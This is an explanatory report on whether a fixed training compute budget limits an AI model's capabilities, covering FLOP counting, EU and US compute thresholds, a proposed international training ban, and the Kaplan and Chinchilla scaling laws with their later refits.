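# Whether a fixed training compute budget bounds what a model can do

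## What a training compute budget is and three ways it could be a limit

A training compute budget is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. Budgets for language models run from around 10^22 FLOP for small ones to well over 10^25 for the largest. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and larger budgets have generally produced better models, so researchers use the budget to forecast performance and governments use it to decide which models deserve attention. Some proposals would forbid training above a set budget. Such a ban only makes sense if a small budget limits how good a model can be, which is less obvious than it sounds.

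A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible continuation. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a given text, the probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A model may have from hundreds of millions to trillions of them. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average error in these predictions. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of one quarter, the loss on that token is −ln(1/4), or about 1.39. If it gave that token a probability of 1, the loss is zero.

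Post-training is the training that comes after the main run. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Inference is the use of the finished model. It also uses compute, sometimes a great deal, but that compute doesn't count towards the training budget.

### Counting the operations

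The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the budget in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. To process one token, the computer multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. This is the forward pass. The backward pass works out how the error would change if each parameter changed, and it takes about twice as much work: one multiplication and one addition per parameter to carry the error back to the previous layer, and the same again to find the correction for the parameter itself. Two and four make six.

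The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which tell developers how to count for the purposes of EU law, work through several real models without naming them. One has 3.8 billion parameters and saw 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Running that model requires only the forward pass, which takes about 7.6 × 10^9 FLOP per token, so the whole training run used as much compute as generating about ten billion answers of a thousand tokens each. Another model on the list has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its budget was larger, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Scaling laws, which are fitted curves relating parameters and tokens to loss, are used to estimate how best to divide a budget between the two.

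The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so for them N has to mean the active parameters. One can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30 per cent. Errors of this size hardly matter when the thresholds in dispute differ by a factor of ten.

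### What goes into the count

Much larger differences come from deciding which computations to count as part of a model's training. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on an open model, gives an unusually explicit breakdown: 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP for pretraining, about 1.4 × 10^21 for two further stages for longer texts, and 3.6 × 10^20 for post-training, which is less than one per cent of the total. Erben and colleagues reach a similar share, roughly one per cent, for the fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B, but they cite about 20 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, which its developer trained to reason at length before answering. Leaving out post-training is therefore no longer harmless, and published figures still differ in what they cover. The budget in *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model, includes pretraining, distillation and fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. For one of the rival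 models in the same chart, the figure includes a middle stage of one trillion tokens but none of the pretraining before it. Comparing such figures directly could make a model look more efficient than it is.

Making training data also takes compute. The extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, which reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, the search that produced one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the training step would therefore miss more than 99 per cent of the compute. Language-model developers do something comparable when they have a model write many solutions to a problem and then train on the best.

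The EU rules deal with this case directly. The general principle is that developers count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. But the European Commission also lists what developers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work;
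- experiments whose only product is a lesson for the researchers, including failed ones;
- training a reward model, which scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning;
- training the "parent" model in distillation, where a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one.

There are sensible reasons for these exclusions. For example, nobody can reliably tell public synthetic data from other public text. But the last exclusion matters a lot for the question of limits, because a small model can learn from the answers of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute while its official budget stays small. The experiments matter too, because they lead to better training methods, which raise what every later budget can achieve.

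If the original developer trains a model further after release, the extra compute counts toward the same total. Another company that modifies the model, however, takes on a provider's duties only when it uses more than one-third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The post-training shares above suggest that a model can change considerably with less compute than that.

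### Absolute, recipe and dated limits

A model's performance depends on its training compute budget, its recipe (architecture, data, optimizer and schedule), its post-training and how much inference compute the user uses. Let S(C, m, i) be a model's score on some task, where C is the training budget, m is the method (both recipe and post-training) and i is the inference compute. "The budget bounds performance" then means that S never exceeds some ceiling B(C). The meaning of this claim depends on which methods m it covers.

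An absolute limit covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of yet. One model that scores above B(C) on a budget of C or less would refute it, no matter how or when the model was made. Establishing the limit takes a mathematical proof, because no number of models scoring below B(C) can rule out a future method that does better.

A recipe limit is the ceiling on what one fixed training method can score at each budget. Researchers estimate it by training one architecture on one dataset with one schedule at a series of budgets and plotting the scores as a curve. To refute the limit, someone has to run the same recipe at the same budget and beat the curve by more than differences in random initialization would explain. Beating it with better data doesn't refute it, because that changes the recipe. Scaling-law fits are claims of this sort. Researchers can test them well,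 but they are little help in predicting what a competitor might do next year.

A dated limit lies between these two and covers the best methods known up to a stated date. For example, "with what people knew in October 2026, nobody could do better than this on 10^24 FLOP". A team could refute this claim by combining techniques that were already public on that date and scoring higher. A better method invented in 2028 would leave the claim true but make it useless. Most people seem to mean this kind of limit when they call compute a proxy for capability. Erben and colleagues, for instance, hold that a smaller budget constrains what a model can do "under the current training paradigm".

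A dated limit that was correct on the day of training may later understate what the model can do, because the model's parameters can be stored for years and combined with post-training and inference methods that did not exist when the main run ended. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, describes the assumption behind such thresholds as "a model's training compute bounds its eventual capabilities". A dated limit cannot bound "eventual" capabilities unless it includes a margin for later improvements.

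Any of these claims also has to specify i, the amount of inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate inference, reports that no existing threshold regime attaches an obligation to inference compute. A regulator could rely on a ceiling only if it held for as much inference compute as a determined user can pay for.

### A trigger for scrutiny and a ban

| Rule or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | Effect |
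|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | above 10^23 | Indicative criterion, with exceptions both ways |
| EU, systemic risk | above 10^25 | Presumption; duty to notify, evaluate and mitigate |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked) | above 10^26 | Duty to report |
| California SB 53 (2025) | above 10^26 | Disclosure duties for developers |
| MIRI proposal | 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
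| MIRI proposal, post-training alone | above 10^23 | Ban |
| MIRI proposal | above 10^24 | Ban |

The EU threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the law as of 27 July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces. The law presumes that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also allows for models whose capabilities don't match their training compute. A developer can contest the presumption with benchmark results or forecasts, but bears the burden of proof. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

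None of this requires compute to be a ceiling, and the people who want the threshold changed do not treat it as one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross 10^25 within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Erben and colleagues had already advised raising the threshold to 10^26 to reduce the caseload, so that regulators could concentrate on the ten or twenty most advanced models. The threshold still matters to developers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The American figures in the table likewise determine who has to report or disclose. Toh and Jain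 (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that a large budget can move a model into a stricter category but a small one should not exempt it.

A ban on training runs above a certain size assumes that the compute budget puts a ceiling on what a model can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written on behalf of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out the best-developed version of such a ban. Its limit of 10^24 FLOP is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24, would both have been illegal to train. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the authorities have to approve and monitor each run, so they could in principle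 stop one that looked alarming. Below 10^22, a run needs no approval and nobody monitors it. The plan therefore depends on nobody being able to make something dangerous with less than 10^22 FLOP, because a single exception could be the disaster the agreement is meant to prevent.

The proposal also forbids anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Each H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips achieve half of that in practice, 16 of them need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP and about fifteen days to reach 10^22. The chip limit therefore makes it hard to cross the upper threshold in secret, but does very little to stop anyone from secretly crossing the lower one.

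Scher and colleagues do not claim to have found an absolute limit. They write that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and that what developers can get from a given scale rises quickly as algorithms and data improve, so they would also restrict research into better algorithms. In the terms used above, they rely on a dated limit and try to keep the date from moving. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) also want hard caps, but accept that better methods would soon make any fixed figure obsolete. They would have a panel of experts revise it regularly with the help of capability evaluations.

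The proposed figures suggest that no one knows much about where a ceiling might lie. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them name a number, and their outright bans begin at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Thresholds in earlier proposals, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) collects, go down to 10^21. Some of this spread reflects different appetites for risk and views of what to regulate, but a millionfold range would be surprising if the proposals started from a known relation between budget and danger.

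## How Kaplan and Hoffmann divide a budget between parameters and tokens

Formulas can predict a model's loss from its training FLOP, though nobody has one that predicts how dangerous the model will be. Developers trust the loss formulas enough to plan very expensive training runs with them.

The loss depends on both the size of the compute budget C and how a developer divides it between parameters N and tokens D. Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer can use the same C to train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. A very small model cannot capture much of what is in the text, however long it trains, while a very large one uses up the budget before it has learned much. The compute-optimal split is the one between these extremes that gives the lowest loss.

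Two studies estimated how best to divide a training compute budget between parameters and tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, concluded that developers should spend extra compute mainly on larger models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Both teams fitted power laws, relations of the form y = kx^p in which every tenfold increase in x multiplies y by 10^p, so most of their disagreement is over the value of one exponent.

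### The 2020 study

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, on text from 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, about 23 billion tokens in total. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embedding parameters, which convert each token into a list of numbers. They trained some models on the whole dataset and others on subsets as small as 22 million tokens.

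Most other settings stayed the same from run to run. The standard run adjusted the parameters 250,000 times, each time using a batch of about 524,000 tokens. The learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments, rose over the first 3,000 steps and then fell to zero along a cosine curve. The team also varied the network's shape and found that it hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

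They summarised the results in three laws:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, when the model has plenty of data and trains until it stops improving;

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095, for a large model with limited data;

L(C_min) = (2.7 × 10^28 / C_min)^0.050, when the developer picks the best model size for the budget and has enough data.

C_min is the training compute in FLOP after a correction explained below. The exponents are small, so doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5 per cent, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 11 per cent. But people took the compute law seriously because it held over eight orders of magnitude.

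The Kaplan paper gives two answers for how the best model size, N, grows with the compute budget, C, and later authors quote both. For one, the team used the training runs without adjustment, found the best model size at each level of compute, and fitted a line through those sizes. On this line N grows as C^0.88, a figure that Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, take from one of the Kaplan paper's plots. Kaplan and colleagues did not rely on it, because all these runs had used the same batch size.

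A larger batch makes each adjustment more accurate, since it averages over more text. Beyond a certain size, however, the additional tokens improve the adjustment very little and most of their compute is wasted. The team measured this critical batch size and found that it depends on the loss the model has reached:

B_crit ≈ 2 × 10^8 / L^4.76 tokens.

At a loss of 4 the critical batch is about 270,000 tokens, and at a loss of 3 about 1.1 million. The fixed batch of 524,000 tokens was therefore wasteful for weak models and reasonable for good ones. To correct for this, the team estimated how much compute each run would have needed with a very small batch:

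C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit).

The corrected figure is about a third of the compute actually used for a run that reached a loss of 4, and about two-thirds for a run that reached 3. The correction reduces small budgets by a much larger factor than large ones, so the same increase in model size spans a wider range of compute, and the exponent drops from 0.88 to 0.73. Porian and colleagues later reproduced both numbers fairly closely. They got 0.84 and 0.86 on two datasets when they copied the fixed batch and schedule, and 0.72 when they tuned the batch size and other settings for each model.

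The adjusted exponent became known as Kaplan's law. If N grows as C^0.73, D can only grow as C^0.27, and most of the extra tokens go into larger batches, with hardly any increase in the number of steps. The best use of a budget is then to train a very large model and stop early, when its loss is still about 10 per cent above its converged value. The team estimated that this takes 65 per cent less compute than reaching the same loss with a smaller model trained almost to convergence. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote. Developers followed this approach with GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion), all trained on 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer.

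None of the three laws has a floor, so the predicted loss approaches zero as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues knew this was impossible, because text is partly unpredictable, but they saw no flattening in their data. They also noticed that two of their laws must eventually contradict each other. A model trained on D tokens cannot reach a loss below L(D), and if D grows only as about C^0.27, this bound falls more slowly than the loss predicted by the compute law. The two curves meet near 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, at around 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7. They conjectured that by this point a transformer would have extracted all the reliable information in natural-language text.

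The crossing point would have marked a limit on loss for a whole architecture, at a budget not much larger than the one Gopher received a year later. Kaplan et al. cautioned that the estimate was uncertain, since small changes in the exponents could move the point by a factor of ten in either direction. The argument also depends on the number of tokens growing slowly with compute, which Hoffmann et al. disputed.

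### The 2022 study

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. The largest had 16 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest in Kaplan's study, and most had more than 500 million. These counts included the embedding parameters, which Kaplan's had left out. The text came from MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news and code, which was large enough to train each model without repeating data. The team mostly relied on existing rules of thumb for settings such as batch size.

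Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the learning-rate schedule, matching it to the length of each run. In Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 study, the learning rate fell to zero over 131 billion tokens, so a model judged after 10 billion tokens was still making large adjustments and had a higher loss than it would have had with a shorter schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that this had caused the earlier preference for large models, although Porian and colleagues trace most of the gap between the two results to other choices.

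They then estimated the best split in three ways.

The first method uses the lowest points of the training curves. The team trained each model size four times, with the longest schedule sixteen times the length of the shortest, and plotted the loss against the compute used so far. At each of 1,500 levels of compute C, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its parameter count N and the number of tokens D it had seen. Power laws fitted to these points give N ∝ C^0.50 and D ∝ C^0.50.

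The second method fixes the compute in advance. The team chose nine budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP and at each one trained models of various sizes, giving each model just enough tokens to use up the budget. At each budget, the final loss falls as model size increases from models that are too small, then rises because the larger models have seen too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each of these curves to find the best model size for that budget. A power law fitted to the nine minima gives exponents of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens. This is perhaps the most convincing of the three methods, because it compares finished models and the minimum is easy to see. The team repeated it on two other datasets and got parameter exponents of 0.50 on C4, a collection of web text, and 0.53 on GitHub code.

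In the third method, the team fitted one formula for the loss to the final results of all the runs and used it to calculate the best split. The exponents are 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

| Estimate | N grows as | D grows as | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, uncorrected | C^0.88 | C^0.12 | 7.6 × parameters, 1.3 × tokens |
| 2020, corrected for batch size | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | 5.4 × parameters, 1.9 × tokens |
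| 2022, lowest points of training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 3.2 × parameters, 3.2 × tokens |
| 2022, equal-compute curves | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 3.1 × parameters, 3.2 × tokens |
| 2022, parametric formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 2.9 × parameters, 3.5 × tokens |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the number of parameters by about 5.4 under the corrected 2020 law and by about 3.2 under an equal split. These factors compound, so after three such increases the corrected 2020 law gives a model about 155 times as large as the first one, and an equal split gives one about 32 times as large.

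The team also tested the two laws directly at 10^21 FLOP. Kaplan's law gives an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and the first of the 2022 methods gives 2.86 billion. They trained one model close to each size, with the same batch size, maximum learning rate and ratio of depth to width. They trained the smaller model on about 60 billion tokens and the larger one on about 35 billion. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

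### Deriving the split from a formula for the loss

The formula behind the third method is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect predictor. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

To find the best split, one minimises this loss while keeping C = 6ND fixed. The constraint gives D = C/(6N), so the loss becomes a function of N alone:

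L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β.

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises, because a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. At the minimum the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0.

Multiplying by N and moving one term across gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Making the model 1 per cent larger lowers the parameter penalty by α per cent, but it also leaves compute for about 1 per cent fewer tokens, which raises the data penalty by β per cent. This condition describes the best split, where the fall in one penalty equals the rise in the other and shifting compute either way would not lower their total.

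Putting D = C/(6N) back in and solving for N gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)),

and dividing C/6 by this N gives

D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)).

So N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). A larger data exponent β makes N grow faster because additional tokens then reduce the data penalty quickly, so fewer are needed and more compute is left for parameters. If α and β were equal, N and D would both grow as the square root of C, and the number of tokens per parameter would stay constant.

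Inserting the optimal N into A/N^α gives something proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and inserting the optimal D into B/D^β gives the same power. The best loss at each budget is therefore

L = E + K·C^(−αβ/(α+β)),

with K a constant. This is the loss frontier. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, who carry out the same derivation, put the last exponent at −0.155 with the original constants. Ten times the compute then removes about 30 per cent of the reducible loss, which is the part above E, and removing half of it takes almost 90 times the compute. With the constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues obtained by refitting the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), the exponent is −0.178 and halving takes about 50 times the compute.

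In this formula, no budget can push the loss below E, however the developer divides it. But nothing in the formula requires A, B, α and β to stay the same when the training method changes, so the frontier is what the previous section called a recipe limit. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend that future work try to raise α and β.

### A budget of 10^24 FLOP

The first of the 2022 methods gives an optimum of 8.0 billion tokens for a model with 400 million parameters, 20.2 billion for one with 1 billion and 205 billion for one with 10 billion. The rule that a compute-optimal model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter comes from these projections. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the original paper differ by up to 15 per cent from those implied by the architectures it lists.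 They refitted the data with three different sets of counts and got a ratio close to 20 each time.

With D = 20N, the budget is C = 6N × 20N = 120N². At MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP,

N = √(10^24 / 120) ≈ 91 billion parameters,

D = 20N ≈ 1.8 trillion tokens.

The predicted loss is

L ≈ 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.15 = 1.92.

A model with this loss gives the actual next token a probability of about 15 per cent, taking the geometric average over many tokens. A perfect predictor would give it about 18 per cent. The predicted loss changes slightly with the constants used. It is 1.90 with the four-decimal values of α and β that Pearce and Song list, and 1.96 with the refitted constants.

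At 10^24 FLOP, the parametric formula with unrounded constants puts the optimum at about 52 billion parameters and 3.2 trillion tokens, or 62 tokens per parameter rather than 20. The best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute because the formula's α is larger than its β. But the predicted loss at this optimum is only 0.003 lower than at 20 tokens per parameter, so two researchers can disagree by a factor of almost two about the best model size and still expect practically the same loss. Kaplan and colleagues had similarly estimated from their own formula that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs at most 20 per cent more compute to reach the same loss.

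Larger departures from the optimal split do raise the loss. Extending the corrected 2020 law to 10^24 FLOP, far outside its tested range, gives a model with 1.2 trillion parameters trained on only 140 billion tokens. The 2022 formula predicts a loss of 2.03 for that model.

Developers also depart from the optimum on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which compares well-known models with the rule, stresses that 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the training loss for a given training budget. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a developer who expects heavy use may train it on far more tokens per parameter.

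The 600-million-parameter model among the European Commission's examples was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter. The formula predicts a loss of about 2.18 for it, against 2.00 for a model trained with the same budget on 20 tokens per parameter. These figures are rough, since none of the runs used to fit the formula went beyond 500 billion tokens, but they show how judging by budget can overstate the quality of a small model trained for a very long time.

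### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues ran the largest test of their 2022 results by training a new model, Chinchilla. Gopher's training had used an estimated 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP for 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, about one token per parameter. According to the three methods, the best model for that budget had between 40 and 70 billion parameters, so they gave Chinchilla 70 billion and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. They describe the two budgets as equal, but the match is approximate, since the 6ND estimate gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. A difference of that size would lower the loss very little.

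| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. It also predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a large collection of text from varied sources. Earlier, 73 forecasters had predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4 per cent by June 2023. Chinchilla passed that score more than a year early, with about the same compute as Gopher.

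Besides the different split, Chinchilla had a better optimizer, a more precise copy of its parameters during training, a slightly different tokenizer and a somewhat different mix of text. In a side experiment with 680-million-parameter models, the new optimizer and the more precise copy clearly improved the loss on their own, so part of Chinchilla's lead comes from them. The team trained each large model only once. They also warn that Chinchilla saw four times as much text and may have seen more of the test passages, so they put less weight on the language-modelling results than on MMLU and BIG-bench. The comparison at 10^21 FLOP avoids most of these problems and also favours a smaller model trained on more text.

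The same budget therefore produced two clearly different levels of performance. The parametric formula roughly estimates how much compute this difference represents. It predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. It also predicts a loss of 1.99 for a model with 35 billion parameters trained on 700 billion tokens, which would take about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, between a quarter and a third of what Gopher used. If a government had capped training compute at Gopher's budget in 2021 to keep models from becoming more capable than Gopher, the cap would have been three to four times too high by March 2022.

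## How firmly the best loss at a budget is known

At 10^24 FLOP, the best model size under the 2020 law is about thirteen times as large as under the 2022 law. Later researchers worked out what had gone wrong in the 2020 study. They also found faults in the 2022 study, which affect the predicted loss more than the recommended split of compute between model size and training data.

### Why the 2020 exponent was too high

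Much of the error came from counting parameters without the embeddings. This hardly matters for a large model, but a very small one consists mostly of embeddings. Pearce and Song fitted a relation to the architectures in the 2022 study:

total parameters ≈ N + 47,491 × N^(1/3),

where N is the count without embeddings. If N is 1 billion, the second term adds about 5 per cent. If N is 1 million, it adds 4.7 million, so Kaplan's way of counting misses more than four-fifths of the model.

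When embeddings dominate, the total parameter count grows only as N^(1/3), where N excludes embeddings, so the parameter penalty falls as N^(−α/3) instead of N^(−α). Replacing α with α/3 in the exponent β/(α+β), derived in the previous section, gives about 0.76 with the refitted constants, compared with 0.51 for the full count. Someone who leaves out the embeddings of very small models will therefore get an exponent close to Kaplan's even if Hoffmann's formula is exactly right.

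Pearce and Song simulated training curves from that formula for 20 model sizes spanning Kaplan's range. The fitted exponent was 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. They also trained five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters. From the same runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's uncorrected exponent, then removed the suspected causes one at a time, in over 900 training runs with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it, except that the last row goes back to a constant learning rate.

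| Change to the 2020 set-up | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and optimizer for each model size | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The last layer turns the network's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the count understates the compute of the smallest models by roughly 90 per cent and of the largest by 10 per cent.

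Kaplan's warmup, during which the learning rate rose, lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens. On a small budget, the best training run for a small model is shorter than that, so these models had to train for too long just to finish warmup. Small budgets therefore seemed to need a lot of text, and the best number of tokens seemed to grow slowly as the budget increased. The fixed batch size caused a similar problem, since a small model made only a few hundred updates before it reached its budget.

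Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate decay, but matching it to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the exponent in the last row is about 0.50 without any decay. With all the corrections made, the fitted law predicts a model size within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's actual size at Chinchilla's budget.

The two explanations mostly agree. Pearce and Song explain the corrected figure of 0.73, in which most of the remaining error came from the counting. Porian and colleagues started from the raw figure, so batch size and warmup account for more of the change in their explanation.

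Pearce and Song also explain why the two studies report such different rates of improvement. In Kaplan's uncorrected law the whole loss falls as C^(−0.057), while in Hoffmann's only the part above the irreducible loss E falls, as C^(−0.178) with the refitted constants. At a loss of 3, with E at 1.82, about 40 per cent of the loss is reducible, so an exponent of 0.178 on that part is equivalent to about 0.07 on the whole loss.

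### Refitting the 2022 formula

Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have Hoffmann's data, so they recovered 245 training runs from the coloured points in one of the paper's figures. The colour scale fixes each loss to within about 0.01. They left out five runs that the formula could not fit and got

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

The original fit was wrong because the fitting program stopped before it reached the best constants, as one of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed. This also explains why the paper gave such a narrow range for the parameter exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500. The refitted exponent is 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02, which agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods.

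The five excluded runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their losses were up to 70 per cent higher than those of other models with similar compute. Including them hardly changes the split, since the exponent stays at 0.51 and the best ratio rises from about 20 tokens per parameter to about 26. But it clearly raises the floor, E, from 1.82 to 1.89, and it also raises β from 0.37 to 0.45.

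In the 10^24 FLOP example from the previous section, the refit raised the predicted loss from 1.90 to 1.96, and including the five runs raised it again to 2.00. On the refitted curve, lowering the loss from 1.96 to 1.90 takes about 17 times the compute. The largest run in the recovered data used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so all three predictions extrapolate by a factor of more than 75 in compute.

Schaeffer and colleagues distorted the parameter counts to test how much the results depend on them. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes A but barely changes α. Adding the same number to every count distorts the fit more, because it affects small models most, as Kaplan's omission of the embeddings did. When they varied this number from about −40 million to +40 million, α went from 0.20 to 0.48 and E from 1.57 to 1.90. They conclude that developers can still rely on the 20-to-1 rule. That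 seems right for errors of the size they found in the original paper, but their results are less reassuring about E, the floor on the loss.

Hoffmann's equal-compute method fits a symmetric parabola to the curve of loss against model size, which generally isn't symmetric. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) attributes systematic biases to this asymmetry and to sets of runs not centred on the minimum. If the bias shifts every minimum by the same factor, the exponent is unaffected. If the factor changes as budgets grow, the exponent is wrong too, and the error gets worse the further one extrapolates.

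### A formula in which size and data interact

The refits above all keep Hoffmann's additive formula, in which a larger model lowers the loss by the same amount however much text it has seen. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a paper from Meta, found that this is not quite true. They estimated the slopes of the loss directly from a grid of training runs and found that a larger model helps more when it also has more text. They propose

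L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

With k = 1 this is Hoffmann's formula. On the two main grids of runs, their own and a public one called Farseer, the best fit has k between 0.31 and 0.45. They fitted both formulas to part of the data and measured the average error on runs they had held back:

| Runs held back | Additive formula | With k |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's grid: 3 runs at about 10^22 FLOP | 5.17% | 0.70% |
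| Farseer: 7 runs with larger models and more text | 2.46% | 2.31% |
| Hoffmann's data: largest model size | 1.16% | 1.28% |
| Hoffmann's data: most training tokens | 0.63% | 0.51% |

The impressive result in the top row is based on three runs, and on Hoffmann's data the extra constant makes little difference. The new formula did better in another test, where the team predicted the 112 Farseer runs that used the most compute from runs that used less. Its average error was 0.6 per cent, against 2.3 per cent for the additive formula. But for runs near the optimal ratio, a simple power law fitted separately at each ratio was slightly more accurate than either formula.

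The new formula also lowers the estimate of E, the irreducible loss. On Meta's own runs, E falls from 1.75 to 1.14, which means a perfect predictor would give the actual next token an average probability of about 32 per cent instead of 17 per cent. On Farseer, E falls from 0.45 to 0.03. Videau and colleagues do not believe that the true irreducible loss is near zero. None of their runs came close enough to it to show where it is, so the data cannot distinguish a constant E from a term that declines slowly. E in these formulas is therefore a poor guide to the lowest loss any model could reach.

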